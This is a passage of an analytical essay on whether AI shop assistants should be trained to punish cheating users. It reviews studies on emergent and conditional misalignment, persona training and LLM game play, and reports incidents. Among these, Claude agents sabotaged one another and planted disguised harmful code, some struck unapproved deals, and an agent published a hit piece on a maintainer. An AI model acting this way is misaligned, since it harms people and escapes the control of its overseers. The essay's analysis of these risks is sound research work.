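Both models started each of these tournaments with two of the 24 places. In the longest games, GPT-4o mini gained a third place while Gemini stayed at two. When games had a 25% chance of ending, no player gained or lost places. In the shortest games, GPT-4o mini lost both its places and Gemini finished with 16.

Gemini won the shortest games, but it almost never cooperated in them, so it was exploiting its partners rather than answering their defections. Its victory therefore isn't evidence for retaliation. A threat to defect later couldn't have deterred anyone in those games either, because the chance of another round (δ) was only 0.25.

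Gemini became more forgiving when the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random. It cooperated after 11% of the rounds in which another player had exploited it, up from 3%. In the last tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined Gemini and GPT-4o mini, and each model started with four of the 20 places. After being exploited, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude, the most forgiving, finished with five places, between Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three. Each tournament ran only once, so differences of one or two places could be chance.

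Both players in these games could see when the other defected. A shop's AI assistant has to guess whether a customer is cheating. If it treated suspected cheats as Gemini treated defectors in the longest games, it would retaliate against about 97% of the honest customers it wrongly suspected.

More recent agents can also withdraw cooperation abruptly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) estimated how much weight agents built on Gemini Pro gave to other players' profits in repeated market games. The weight fell to nearly zero as soon as an opponent stopped cooperating. At least one of the prompts told agents to punish exploitation, so the drop may partly reflect their instructions.

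The agents also had to guess what their opponents wanted. They assumed that other players valued things the same way they did, and gave less weight to those players' profits when the results contradicted this assumption. A player with different needs could therefore lose an agent's cooperation without having exploited anyone.

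## Assessing how a punitive disposition could cause severe harm

Most mistakes by a punitive assistant in a linen shop would be small. An honest customer would lose a refund or ruin a duvet cover, and the shop could apologize and pay. A provider also has to consider mistakes that are harder to fix. Training a model to punish might give it other, worse traits. A dispute with a user might escalate. Thousands of copies of the model might make the same error at once, while controlling much more than refunds.

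The evidence here is indirect. It comes from models trained on insecure code, agents fighting over a server, and a chatbot completing arguments about parking spaces. How much each finding should worry a provider depends on how closely the case studied resembles the policy in question, a limited deterrent that the provider trains on purpose.

### How one trained habit can change a character

Developers make an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages and conversations. To predict what a character will say next, it has to represent what that character wants, believes and tends to do. In post-training, developers reinforce some responses and discourage others until the model behaves like a helpful assistant.

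*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result of training as a character called the Assistant. On this view, pre-training produces many possible characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers train the model to give a certain answer to a certain message, the Assistant becomes more like someone who would give that answer.

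Suppose a provider trains its model on conversations in which a customer lies about torn sheets and the assistant responds by cancelling the customer's other order. A manager enforcing a published rule might do that, but so might a clerk who bears grudges and enjoys getting even. Because the examples fit both characters, they could move the model toward either. If they move it toward the clerk, the model could also pick up habits that were not in the training data, such as suspecting people, distorting the truth to get back at them, and not much caring whether it punishes the wrong person.

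A model trained on human writing may have learned spitefulness together with other harmful traits, because these traits tend to occur together in people. Moshagen and colleagues reported in 2018 that spitefulness in a sample of 1,261 people correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy, and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. Human punishers are also poor models for deterrence. Carlsmith and Darley found in 2008 that people deciding on a punishment care more about whether it matches the offense than about whether it prevents future harm. But human writing also describes referees and traffic wardens, who routinely penalize people without bearing them ill will.

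The best-known case of a narrow habit spreading is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

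Research on the model's internal activity supports this explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was stronger in the misaligned versions and also appeared when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the bad behavior worse, and weakening it suppressed the behavior.

Insecure code is a poor stand-in for a deterrent, though, because it harms people who have done nothing wrong, whereas a penalty for a proven lie has a reason behind it and many decent people would approve.

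### The nearest studies to training a punisher

Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism the *Dark Triad*. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four OpenAI models, two Gemini models and one Llama model on answers to questionnaires that measure these traits. The smallest training sets had only 36 items, and none contained an instruction to deceive or hurt anyone. The table compares the original models with versions trained on all three traits together.

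| Test | Original models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed harm that neither moral rules nor good consequences could justify | 22% | 44% |
| Endorsed harm that served a greater good | 50% | 72% |
| Lied to gain at another player's expense | 34% | 48% |

The models also scored lower on empathy, and training them on the opposite answers moved their trait scores the other way. So a small amount of training can shift a wide range of judgments. The study is the closest available to training a punitive trait, but it isn't very close. The models answered set questions with numbers and didn't act in the world. They also learned what amounts to general callousness, whereas a provider training a deterrent would tie each penalty to something the user had done.

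Other work suggests that harmful traits don't always occur together. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) amplified internal features associated with the same three traits in Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. The model's tendency to exploit others increased but its tendency to deceive did not, and the researchers concluded that its antisocial tendencies were separate components. If this is right, a model could learn to punish without also becoming deceptive, but the study tested only one model, with five samples per condition.

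Training a model in one habit may also spread mainly to related traits. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 2,000 accurate, helpful answers rewritten with swear words. The model became crude and sometimes selfish, and a few of its answers were malicious, but mostly it behaved like someone who swears a lot. The experiment was small and informal, but its results fit the persona explanation better than the idea that the model became generally evil. By the same logic, a model trained to punish would acquire the traits that usually accompany punishing, such as suspicion or a tendency to hold grudges. Those traits are milder than a wish to enslave humanity, but more relevant to a shop's customers.

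A provider that finds its assistant too soft can choose a character that is firm but not punitive. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training models to be warm weakens their resistance to people trying to get around their safety rules, and propose a less agreeable persona as a remedy. Such firmness doesn't require ill will, just as a bank clerk can turn down a suspicious caller without wishing the caller harm.

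### A penalty meant only for cheats

A supporter of retaliation could answer that the provider would include penalties in the training data only where the user had cheated, and would mix them with far more friendly conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. Those for dishes containing fish included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A user who mentioned being bored on a road trip got a harmless reply. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the replies were misaligned, though the question had nothing to do with recipes.

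The effect was stronger when prompts resembled code. GPT-4.1, trained on data that was 20% insecure code, gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 31% when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. These models appeared aligned in standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

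The data used to train a deterrent would be similar, showing an assistant that is kind to most users and harsh to those who look like cheats. If the finding carries over, the assistant would pass ordinary tests, and any wider malice would appear in conversations with people who resemble cheats. Because cheats are rare, many of those people would be honest. However, the finding involved poison and sabotaged code. A proportionate penalty is a much weaker sign of bad character, so training on it might cause much less wider malice, or none.

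The best argument that a deterrent could be safe comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad behavior in the training data but change the request so that the behavior becomes acceptable. For example, if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it shows obedience rather than malice, and a model trained on such examples doesn't become broadly misaligned in standard tests. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play, whereas a child praised for real bullying learns to bully. A provider could do the same with penalties by training the model only on conversations in which the shop's written policy requires cancellation after a proven fraud, so that the Assistant looks like a manager following the rulebook.

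Dubiński and colleagues found that the technique helps less than it seems to. The inoculating prompt became a trigger for misalignment, as did some prompts of similar form but opposite meaning. Training the model on its own outputs, or including its reasoning, generally reduced the problem without removing it. Training an assistant to impose penalties that a rule authorizes is therefore probably safer than training it to choose them in anger, but the provider would have to test the assistant in conversations that look like the training data. An assistant that only carries out the shop's written penalties is also hardly exercising a punitive disposition.

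There is evidence that misalignment can be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a small number of correct answers, even from a different subject, was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on bad code. The researchers warned that this may not work for every kind of misalignment. The later results on hidden triggers also leave it unclear how much of the misalignment such a repair removes and how much it only hides.

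### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have trained an assistant to punish only the users who cheat it and then measured what else changed. Researchers have trained AI agents to reciprocate with each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an agent learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game about dividing coins. Another agent, trained by a different method, learned to lie about the rules of a game to claim a larger share from GPT-5 nano. Both results come from games between models, and withholding coins from another agent is very different from canceling a customer's order.

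To test whether a limited deterrent would spread beyond proven liars, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one to impose proportionate penalties for proven lies and the other simply to refuse in the same conversations. They would then compare how the copies treated honest customers, suspected cheats and the provider's own staff. Until someone does this, the probability of such spread is unknown and could be close to zero.

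Researchers have tried to adjust forgiveness directly, and the result was odd. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, worked with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had it answer the same questions in a forgiving and an unforgiving way and recorded its internal activity each time. The average difference between the two sets of recordings is a vector, x, that points from unforgiving to forgiving. They could then steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activity a while it wrote:

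steered activity = a + βx

A positive β should make the model more forgiving and a negative β less so. The researchers tried values from −3 to 3 in games where another player had wronged the model or might have to be punished. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how forgiving each answer sounded.

Positive steering raised the ratings in every game, but it made the model's actual choices less forgiving in the trust game, the costly punishment game and the partner-choice game. In the trust game, the model could send up to $100 to a player who had betrayed it before. Under strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious sign of goodwill. Without steering, it more often sympathized with the other player's difficulties and considered what it might gain by investing. Negative steering had mixed effects, and in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma it made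 the answers sound more forgiving.

The study is very weak evidence that punitiveness spreads. It used steering rather than training, and results from one small model playing single rounds can't show how a large assistant would change. The study is more relevant to whether a provider could keep a deterrent within limits. A test that rates what the assistant writes could miss a change in what it does, so the provider would have to count cancelled orders and withheld refunds.

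The persona explanation also suggests that a punitive model might consider its own developer a wrongdoer, since the developer retrains it and sets its tasks. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant might come to believe that people have mistreated it, for example by forcing it to do menial work. The model could then portray the Assistant as resentful, and the Assistant might sabotage its developer out of revenge. Their argument does not depend on punitive training, but a model trained to penalize wrongdoing would have one more reason to act on such a grievance.

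This harm would be far worse than a feud with a linen customer, but it is also the most speculative of the harms training might cause. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. According to an interview summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, guesses that most of a model's sophisticated goal-directed behavior comes from personas. But he adds that cheating on training tasks may come from a drive that is not fully part of the persona.

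### Agents that mistook a conflict for an attack

Even a model with no punitive training can end up in conflict with other agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment based on something the company had seen in real use. Researchers had three copies of the same Claude model rewrite the same Python program on a shared server, each into a different language. At the start, the copies had no indication that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

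The instructions were incompatible, and nobody in the experiment was hostile. Yet every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. While protecting their own work, the copies began to shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and plant harmful code disguised as a rival's. The attacks became more aggressive as the episodes went on.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on how to settle the matter. The fourth group was episodes that never settled.

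| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by a lockout that the agents later reversed |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some of them after a lockout |

In the successful episodes, the agents realized that the others were following conflicting orders. They apologized to one another in notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict peacefully with a contest to see which version of the program ran best, but the losers then abandoned their assigned task under a deal no user had approved. The agent working in the language Rust had also looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favor Rust.

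The 98% figure is encouraging, but it reflects how the conflicts ended more than what happened before then. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. An hour of sabotage in a customer's account might do lasting damage even if an apology followed.

The experiment is indirect evidence about a limited deterrent. The opponents were AIs in a conflict that researchers had arranged, and each could strike back at machine speed. A linen customer, by contrast, can't lock an assistant out of the shop's computers. The experiment also can't show that punitive training makes escalation worse, because no one had trained the agents to punish.

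It is more informative about the step before punishment, when the agents saw their work disappear and inferred an enemy. A shop's assistant could make the same mistake if a couple shared an account and one partner kept cancelling an order that the other kept placing. A forgiving assistant that suspected bad faith would stop and ask, while a punitive one would have been given a reason by its training to act on the suspicion. The truces also depended on agents dropping a grievance, and training a model to punish every wrong would discourage that. Tit-for-tat would allow a truce, but only between sides that can see each other's moves.

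Models may also punish for the wrong reasons. *Outraged AI* (2025) put 4,068 agents built on four language models, and 1,017 people, in a game where a bystander can punish an unfair split between two others. It concluded that the models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforced fairness, which matters because a deterrent is worth having only if the punisher considers the costs. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and "emotion" here means the feelings they reported.

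### Retaliation against people

Two more pieces of evidence concern how AI agents treat humans. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month, as a volunteer. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands any new code. He describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

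The agent researched his past contributions and personal information, then published a long post attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed the lessons it had drawn, including to fight back. It later published an apology.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. *The Operator Came Forward*, a follow-up post on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's account and the file of instructions that set the agent's personality. The operator called the project a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online. Most of their messages to the agent were a few words long. When it reported the angry reactions, they told it to act more professionally, and they let it run for six more days.

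The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out, push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it, and "Don't stand down". The file also instructed the agent to be decent and to leak nothing private. It contained no order to retaliate and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

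Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. Even if the agent did act on its own, this is a single case involving an agent that switched between several companies' models and had almost no supervision. It also lacked the defined trigger and penalty that a provider's deterrent would have.

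Still, it is the most direct evidence available that an agent may retaliate against a person outside a laboratory. Shambaugh had only enforced a rule, so he was a false positive. The penalty was also public and permanent, so someone searching for his name years later could still find it. Providers should be most concerned by how little instruction it took. If a few lines about standing one's ground were enough, a disposition to penalize wrongdoers might show up in forms nobody planned. However, those instructions came from the person running the agent, whereas a provider that trains a disposition can test it before release.

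*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, a study from Lancaster University, used five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos. The researchers gave the arguments to ChatGPT 4.0 turn by turn and asked for the most plausible next response by one of the people involved. They then scored each turn for rudeness by counting insulting words and phrases, adding a point if it addressed the other person as "you", and adjusting for length.

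ChatGPT's turns were less impolite than the human ones. It used sarcasm and similar indirect digs more often, in 27% of its turns compared with 9% of the human ones. But its rudeness grew by roughly a point every 15 turns, and it eventually wrote insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. The researchers conclude that a heated conversation can gradually override a model's safeguards.

That conclusion goes further than the method allows. ChatGPT was asked to predict what an angry driver would say, so an accurate prediction would sound angry even though nobody had insulted ChatGPT. Each prompt also contained the real argument up to that point, which may have been getting worse, so part of the rise could reflect what the model had just read. The study is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant treats its own users. It does show that the model can produce escalating retaliation when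 asked to play a person who retaliates. This matters if the persona explanation is right, because punitive training might select that kind of persona.

The study also cites a closer test, in which Quan and Chen (2025) found that ChatGPT gave less engaged answers to impolite prompts than to polite ones. This is a mild, unannounced penalty for rudeness, and it may have been unintended. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a harsher precedent in Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that briefly threatened its users and started fights about the date.

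### One mistake in many copies

A clerk with a grudge can mistreat only their own customers, but copies of one assistant tend to behave alike, so a punitive disposition could harm users across many copies. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game together, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited system flooded it with 2.4 million requests, which produced only 117 accepted jobs.

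When many shops judge claims in the same way, the risk changes even if the average number of errors doesn't. Suppose 1,000 shops receive claims with a new kind of genuine phone photo, and any given checker has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a fake. If each shop has a clerk who judges independently, about ten shops will get it wrong, and almost never more than 30. If all the shops use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten shops in both cases. But when ten shops are wrong, their customers can complain and get their money back, whereas if all 1,000 were wrong, the complaints would arrive at the same time and go to people who had never seen the problem before.

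When copies of a forgiving assistant all fall for the same trick, a payout limit can cap the loss. If copies of a punitive assistant all make the same mistake, they harm honest people, and the shop may not notice because each wrongful penalty looks like the policy working as intended. However, a provider can correct every copy with one update, which a chain of shops can't do with its clerks. Anthropic also expects real-world agents to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

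These findings apply fairly directly to a trained deterrent. They depend only on many copies facing similar cases with similar judgment, not on malice or the model's character, and any widely used assistant meets that condition. They don't establish how bad a typical shared mistake would be, which depends on the assistant's authority. In the linen shop, the assistant can at worst cancel orders and give bad advice. The shop agents at Andon Labs already hire staff, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could read their owners' email and run programs. If an assistant with that much access wrongly concluded that its owner was cheating, a penalty it considered proportionate could leave someone without a job or destroy years of records.

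### Spite in powerful systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent enormous suffering caused by AI, has developed this argument furthest. It now gives more weight in its research agenda to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models. An AI indifferent to people may harm them as a side effect of pursuing something else, but one that wants them to suffer would keep looking for ways to hurt them. The Center therefore argues that a powerful AI with malicious traits could be worse than one that destroyed everything of value.

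Its researchers define spite as wanting to frustrate what others want for its own sake, at least under some conditions, so a model that wanted only cheats to suffer would still be spiteful. They accept that an AI might punish to deter, but object to punishment whose aim is to hurt the offender. They also admit that it may be hard to work out which penalties are needed for deterrence.

Training could blur the line between the two. The researchers worry about training in which only the highest-scoring agent survives, because hurting a rival then helps an agent as much as improving its own score, and the agent may come to value the rival's loss. A provider that rewarded an assistant for retaliating could create a similar problem, because it would be rewarding the customer's loss. The model might learn the intended lesson, that false claims should become rare, but it might also learn that it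 is good when people who lie get hurt. In a linen shop, nobody could tell these two lessons apart.

The Center wants to act early because goals tend to last. An AI will usually try to keep its goals, so a spiteful goal could survive into a system with far more power than a shop assistant. The Center's researchers are not confident that anyone can prevent spite in a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong, and they consider their approach only moderately more likely to help than to do harm. Their argument is about how bad it would be if a limited deterrent turned into spite, and is not evidence that it would. How much the argument should affect a provider's decision depends on how likely that is, which nobody has measured.

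The Center's researchers also identify a drawback to removing spite that resembles the case for tit-for-tat. If other AIs can tell that a system is less spiteful, they may offer it worse deals because they have less to fear from it. The researchers expect this effect to be small, because other AIs may not be able to tell how spiteful a system is, or may have committed to a course of action before finding out.

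That reassurance applies less well to a shop. Customers can easily find out how an assistant reacts to a lie by telling one, so a reputation for forgiveness may hurt a shop more than it would hurt an AI bargaining with other AIs. But the shop's losses would mostly be refunds.

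## Deterring exploitation through the provider

The shop and the provider have several ways to make lying unprofitable, and some of them stop exploitation before there is anyone to penalize.

### From spending limits to the courts

Central oversight starts with limits on what the assistant can do. If the linen shop's payment software rejects any refund above $100 unless an employee approves it, a customer gains nothing by talking the assistant into paying $500. The software can also hold a refund until the courier has collected the sheets, or have a second program examine the payment first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard for testing models. If a model tries to break out of the test environment, a monitoring program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

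Rate limits restrict how often an account can do something. Under a limit of 20 messages a day, the journalist who wore Claudius down with more than 140 messages would have needed over a week. Few honest customers send 20 messages in a day, though someone with a complicated order might reach the limit.

Limits and checks apply to every customer, so the shop can use them without accusing anyone, but warnings, suspensions and bans require judging a particular account. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, warnings depend on how much violating behavior there is across the whole account, so a shop could receive one because of what its customers typed. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations, for breaching the terms of service or for signing up from an unsupported location. Banned users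 can still log in to appeal or delete the account, and they can usually export their data.

If the company rejects the appeal, a user may be able to go to an outside body. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets people challenge social media platforms before independent dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that accepts disputes about suspended accounts. But that body covers only Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so someone banned from an AI assistant can't use it. Their only remaining option is to go to court, which few people would do over a cheap subscription. The shop can also sue a dishonest customer or report them to the police, but this is seldom worth the trouble for one set of sheets.

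### What a provider can see

A model in a conversation has access only to what the customer writes and the records the shop shows it, but the provider and the operator can compare conversations. Suppose 40 accounts at the linen shop pay with the same card, each places one order, and 30 of them report torn sheets. If 2% of parcels arrive damaged, 40 honest orders would produce about one claim. Each of the 30 conversations looks ordinary on its own, so an assistant that judged them one by one would have no good reason to suspect anybody.

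Evidence can also come from outside the service. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts whose owners posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Several used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts. A model asked to write one friendly message has no information about the fake agency that will send it.

A provider can also review old conversations, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates how many it can search. This helps when the decisive evidence arrives late. A shop may learn that a customer returned an empty box only weeks after the chat, when the customer's account may still be open. Other people can also report what the company missed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic detection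 with reports from users.

The provider's wider view reduces honest users' privacy somewhat, and it creates a new kind of false positive, since a family may share a card. Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organization because of unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. They can ask for a review, but in the meantime they lose access because of something a colleague may have done.

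### Certainty and severity

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modeled crime as a gamble that people take when it pays on average. Let g be what a liar gains from a successful claim, p the chance that the shop catches the lie, and F the penalty if it does. A caught liar gets no refund, so the average result is (1 − p)g − pF, and lying doesn't pay if

F ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

For an $80 refund, the necessary penalty falls quickly as detection improves.

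| Share of false claims caught | Penalty needed to make lying unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 20% | $320 |
| 40% | $120 |
| 60% | $53 |
| 80% | $20 |
| 95% | $4.21 |

*Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In theory, a shop could save money on checks by catching few liars and penalizing them heavily, but this seems likely to work less well on real offenders.

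Some of his examples concern large jumps in punishment. Richmond, Virginia, began sending people who committed gun crimes to federal courts, where sentences were much longer, with no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offenders face adult courts from the age of 18, but a careful study found no clear drop in offending at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes, who risked at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

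Greater police presence has a more consistent effect. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin distinguishes between police who catch offenders afterwards and police who act as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from trying, and he thinks policing deters crime mainly through the second role. When a shop asks for a video before it pays, the request plays a similar role.

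Deterrence may work less well on refund fraud than on street crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Some researchers also dispute the finding on severity. They argue that Becker's model multiplies the certainty of punishment by its severity, so studies that estimate the two separately can miss the effect of severity.

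Nagin doesn't claim that penalties are unnecessary. He describes an experiment in which people paid overdue fines because they faced a short but almost certain stay in jail if they didn't. The penalty only had to be bad enough that people wanted to avoid it. He argues mostly against lengthening sentences that are already long, and he thinks that lengthening short ones can still deter. Supporters of retaliation can draw on this, since a liar loses nothing when the shop merely refuses the claim, and a first small penalty might deter more than a later increase would.

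An assistant's willingness to punish raises the penalty, F, but doesn't help it notice lies, so the chance of detection, p, stays the same. Better checks raise p and also deny the refund to more of the people who try anyway. Because a higher F makes each mistake worse for an honest customer, the shop has reason to improve its checks first and then set the smallest penalty that deters false claims. For example, it could charge a proven liar for the inspection, under terms the customer saw before filing the claim.

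### Punishment by peers or by an institution

Someone also has to impose the penalty. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares two arrangements in a mathematical model. In peer punishment, individuals punish cheats at their own expense. In pool punishment, people pay in advance into a common fund for punishing cheats, much as taxes fund a police force.

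In the simulations, players in groups of five can each contribute 1 point, which is tripled and divided among the other four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up 2 points ahead, but a free-rider can contribute nothing and still collect from the others. Players can also stay out of the game and earn 1 point. A peer punisher pays 0.7 points to fine a free-rider 0.7 points. A pool punisher pays 0.7 points into the fund before each round, whether or not anyone cheats. Players then tend to copy whoever earns the most.

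When nobody cheats, players spend no points on peer punishment, so each keeps the full 2. Under pool punishment, each keeps only 1.3, because the punishment fund still needs contributions.

Under peer punishment, when everyone contributes, people who wouldn't punish free-riders look the same as those who would. Their numbers can grow unnoticed until hardly anyone is left to punish, and then free-riders take over. A punishment fund fails when people stop paying into it, but it is easy to see who hasn't paid, so the fund can fine them too.

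The outcome depends on whether people who fail to support punishment are fined too. In a limiting case with an exact solution and a population of 100, peer punishers make up about 95% of players in the long run if there are no such fines. If there are, pool punishers take over completely, and the group earns less but its cooperation is more stable. Neither system gets established unless people can choose to stay out of the game.

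An assistant that retaliates resembles a peer punisher, while a provider's enforcement team resembles a shared punishment fund. The provider can easily collect money for monitoring because every subscriber pays for it through the subscription price. Building detectors and running them even in months when everyone is honest can be expensive, but millions of users share the cost.

Peer punishment weakens when individuals leave it to others while still benefiting from it. This wouldn't much affect a single provider's assistants, because training has fixed what they do, and copies of a model can't quietly stop punishing to save effort. The problem would reappear among companies. A provider whose assistant never punished anyone would attract customers who feared unfair treatment elsewhere, and it would still benefit if its rivals' assistants had deterred some cheats.

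The model leaves out the punishment of honest contributors, which is the problem that matters most for a refund assistant. Sigmund and colleagues also explicitly leave open who should oversee those who punish. An institution can reconsider its decisions, but a customer who suspects that an assistant gave bad washing advice out of spite has nowhere to complain unless the shop provides a way.

### Reading the ban and appeal figures

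Anthropic's published figures show how often it reconsiders bans. The July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares that period with the second half of 2025, using figures from the January edition (2026), and with the second half of 2024, using figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
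|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans almost 25-fold, while the share of bans that led to an appeal barely changed, from 3.6% to 3.5%. These totals could mean that Anthropic's detection became less accurate as it banned more accounts, or that its reviewers became more willing to restore them.

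The share of bans that were mistakes would be 0.37% only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. Many probably don't appeal, especially if they were on a free plan and can use another company's assistant.

The 10.6% figure has the opposite problem because it covers only people who appealed, and an honest user has more reason to appeal than someone who runs 3,000 fake accounts and expects to lose some every day. If wrongly banned users appealed at the same rate as other banned users and reviewers decided every case correctly, 10.6% of all bans, or about 1.2 million of 11.4 million, would have been mistakes. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers again made no errors, 84,000 bans, or 0.74%, would have been mistakes.

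Reviewers make mistakes. If they rejected half of the justified appeals, each of these estimates would double. They may also have restored some accounts out of leniency, which would make the estimates too high. Some appeals decided in one half-year also concern bans from the previous one.

Calculating an honest user's risk of a wrongful ban would require the number of honest users as well as the true share of bans that were mistaken. If, hypothetically, 100 million honest people had used Claude in those six months, 84,000 wrongful bans would have affected about one in 1,200 of them. The totals also cover every kind of violation, so they can't be used to estimate how well Anthropic recognizes exploitation.

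Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for non-content user data in the first half of 2026. Its European reporting for 2024 covers only accounts that OpenAI terminated for content-related violations, while Anthropic's total can also include people who signed up from an unsupported country.

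According to the European Commission, social media platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate. Those decisions include deleted posts as well as suspended accounts, though. A high rate can come from careless decisions or careful reviewers, and a company could have a rate of zero by rejecting every appeal.

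### Where oversight fails

The easier it is for banned users to return, the less a ban deters exploitation. AnthropicWHAT, in *Users report Claude account suspensions after payment*, collects complaints from people who lost access soon after paying. One customer attributed the suspension to an automatic ban on certain credit cards and regained access by opening a new account with the same details and a different card. That customer may have been honest, but someone banned for exploitation could do the same.

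Identity checks make it harder for cheats to return unrecognized, and the deterrent value of any lasting penalty depends on recognizing them. Anthropic has begun asking some users to prove who they are, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. But these checks also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

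Appeals can be slow, and an honest user stays banned until someone answers. Anthropic's appeals page has a notice that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. A provider can also make the same mistake with many users at once, as copies of a punitive assistant might. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a commenter mentioned a "mass suspension event" on July 5, 2026. OpenAI's status updates listed the affected accounts as resolved, but the commenter suggested that anyone still suspended probably needed an individual review.

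The most awkward case for central oversight involves a provider watching its own model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior:

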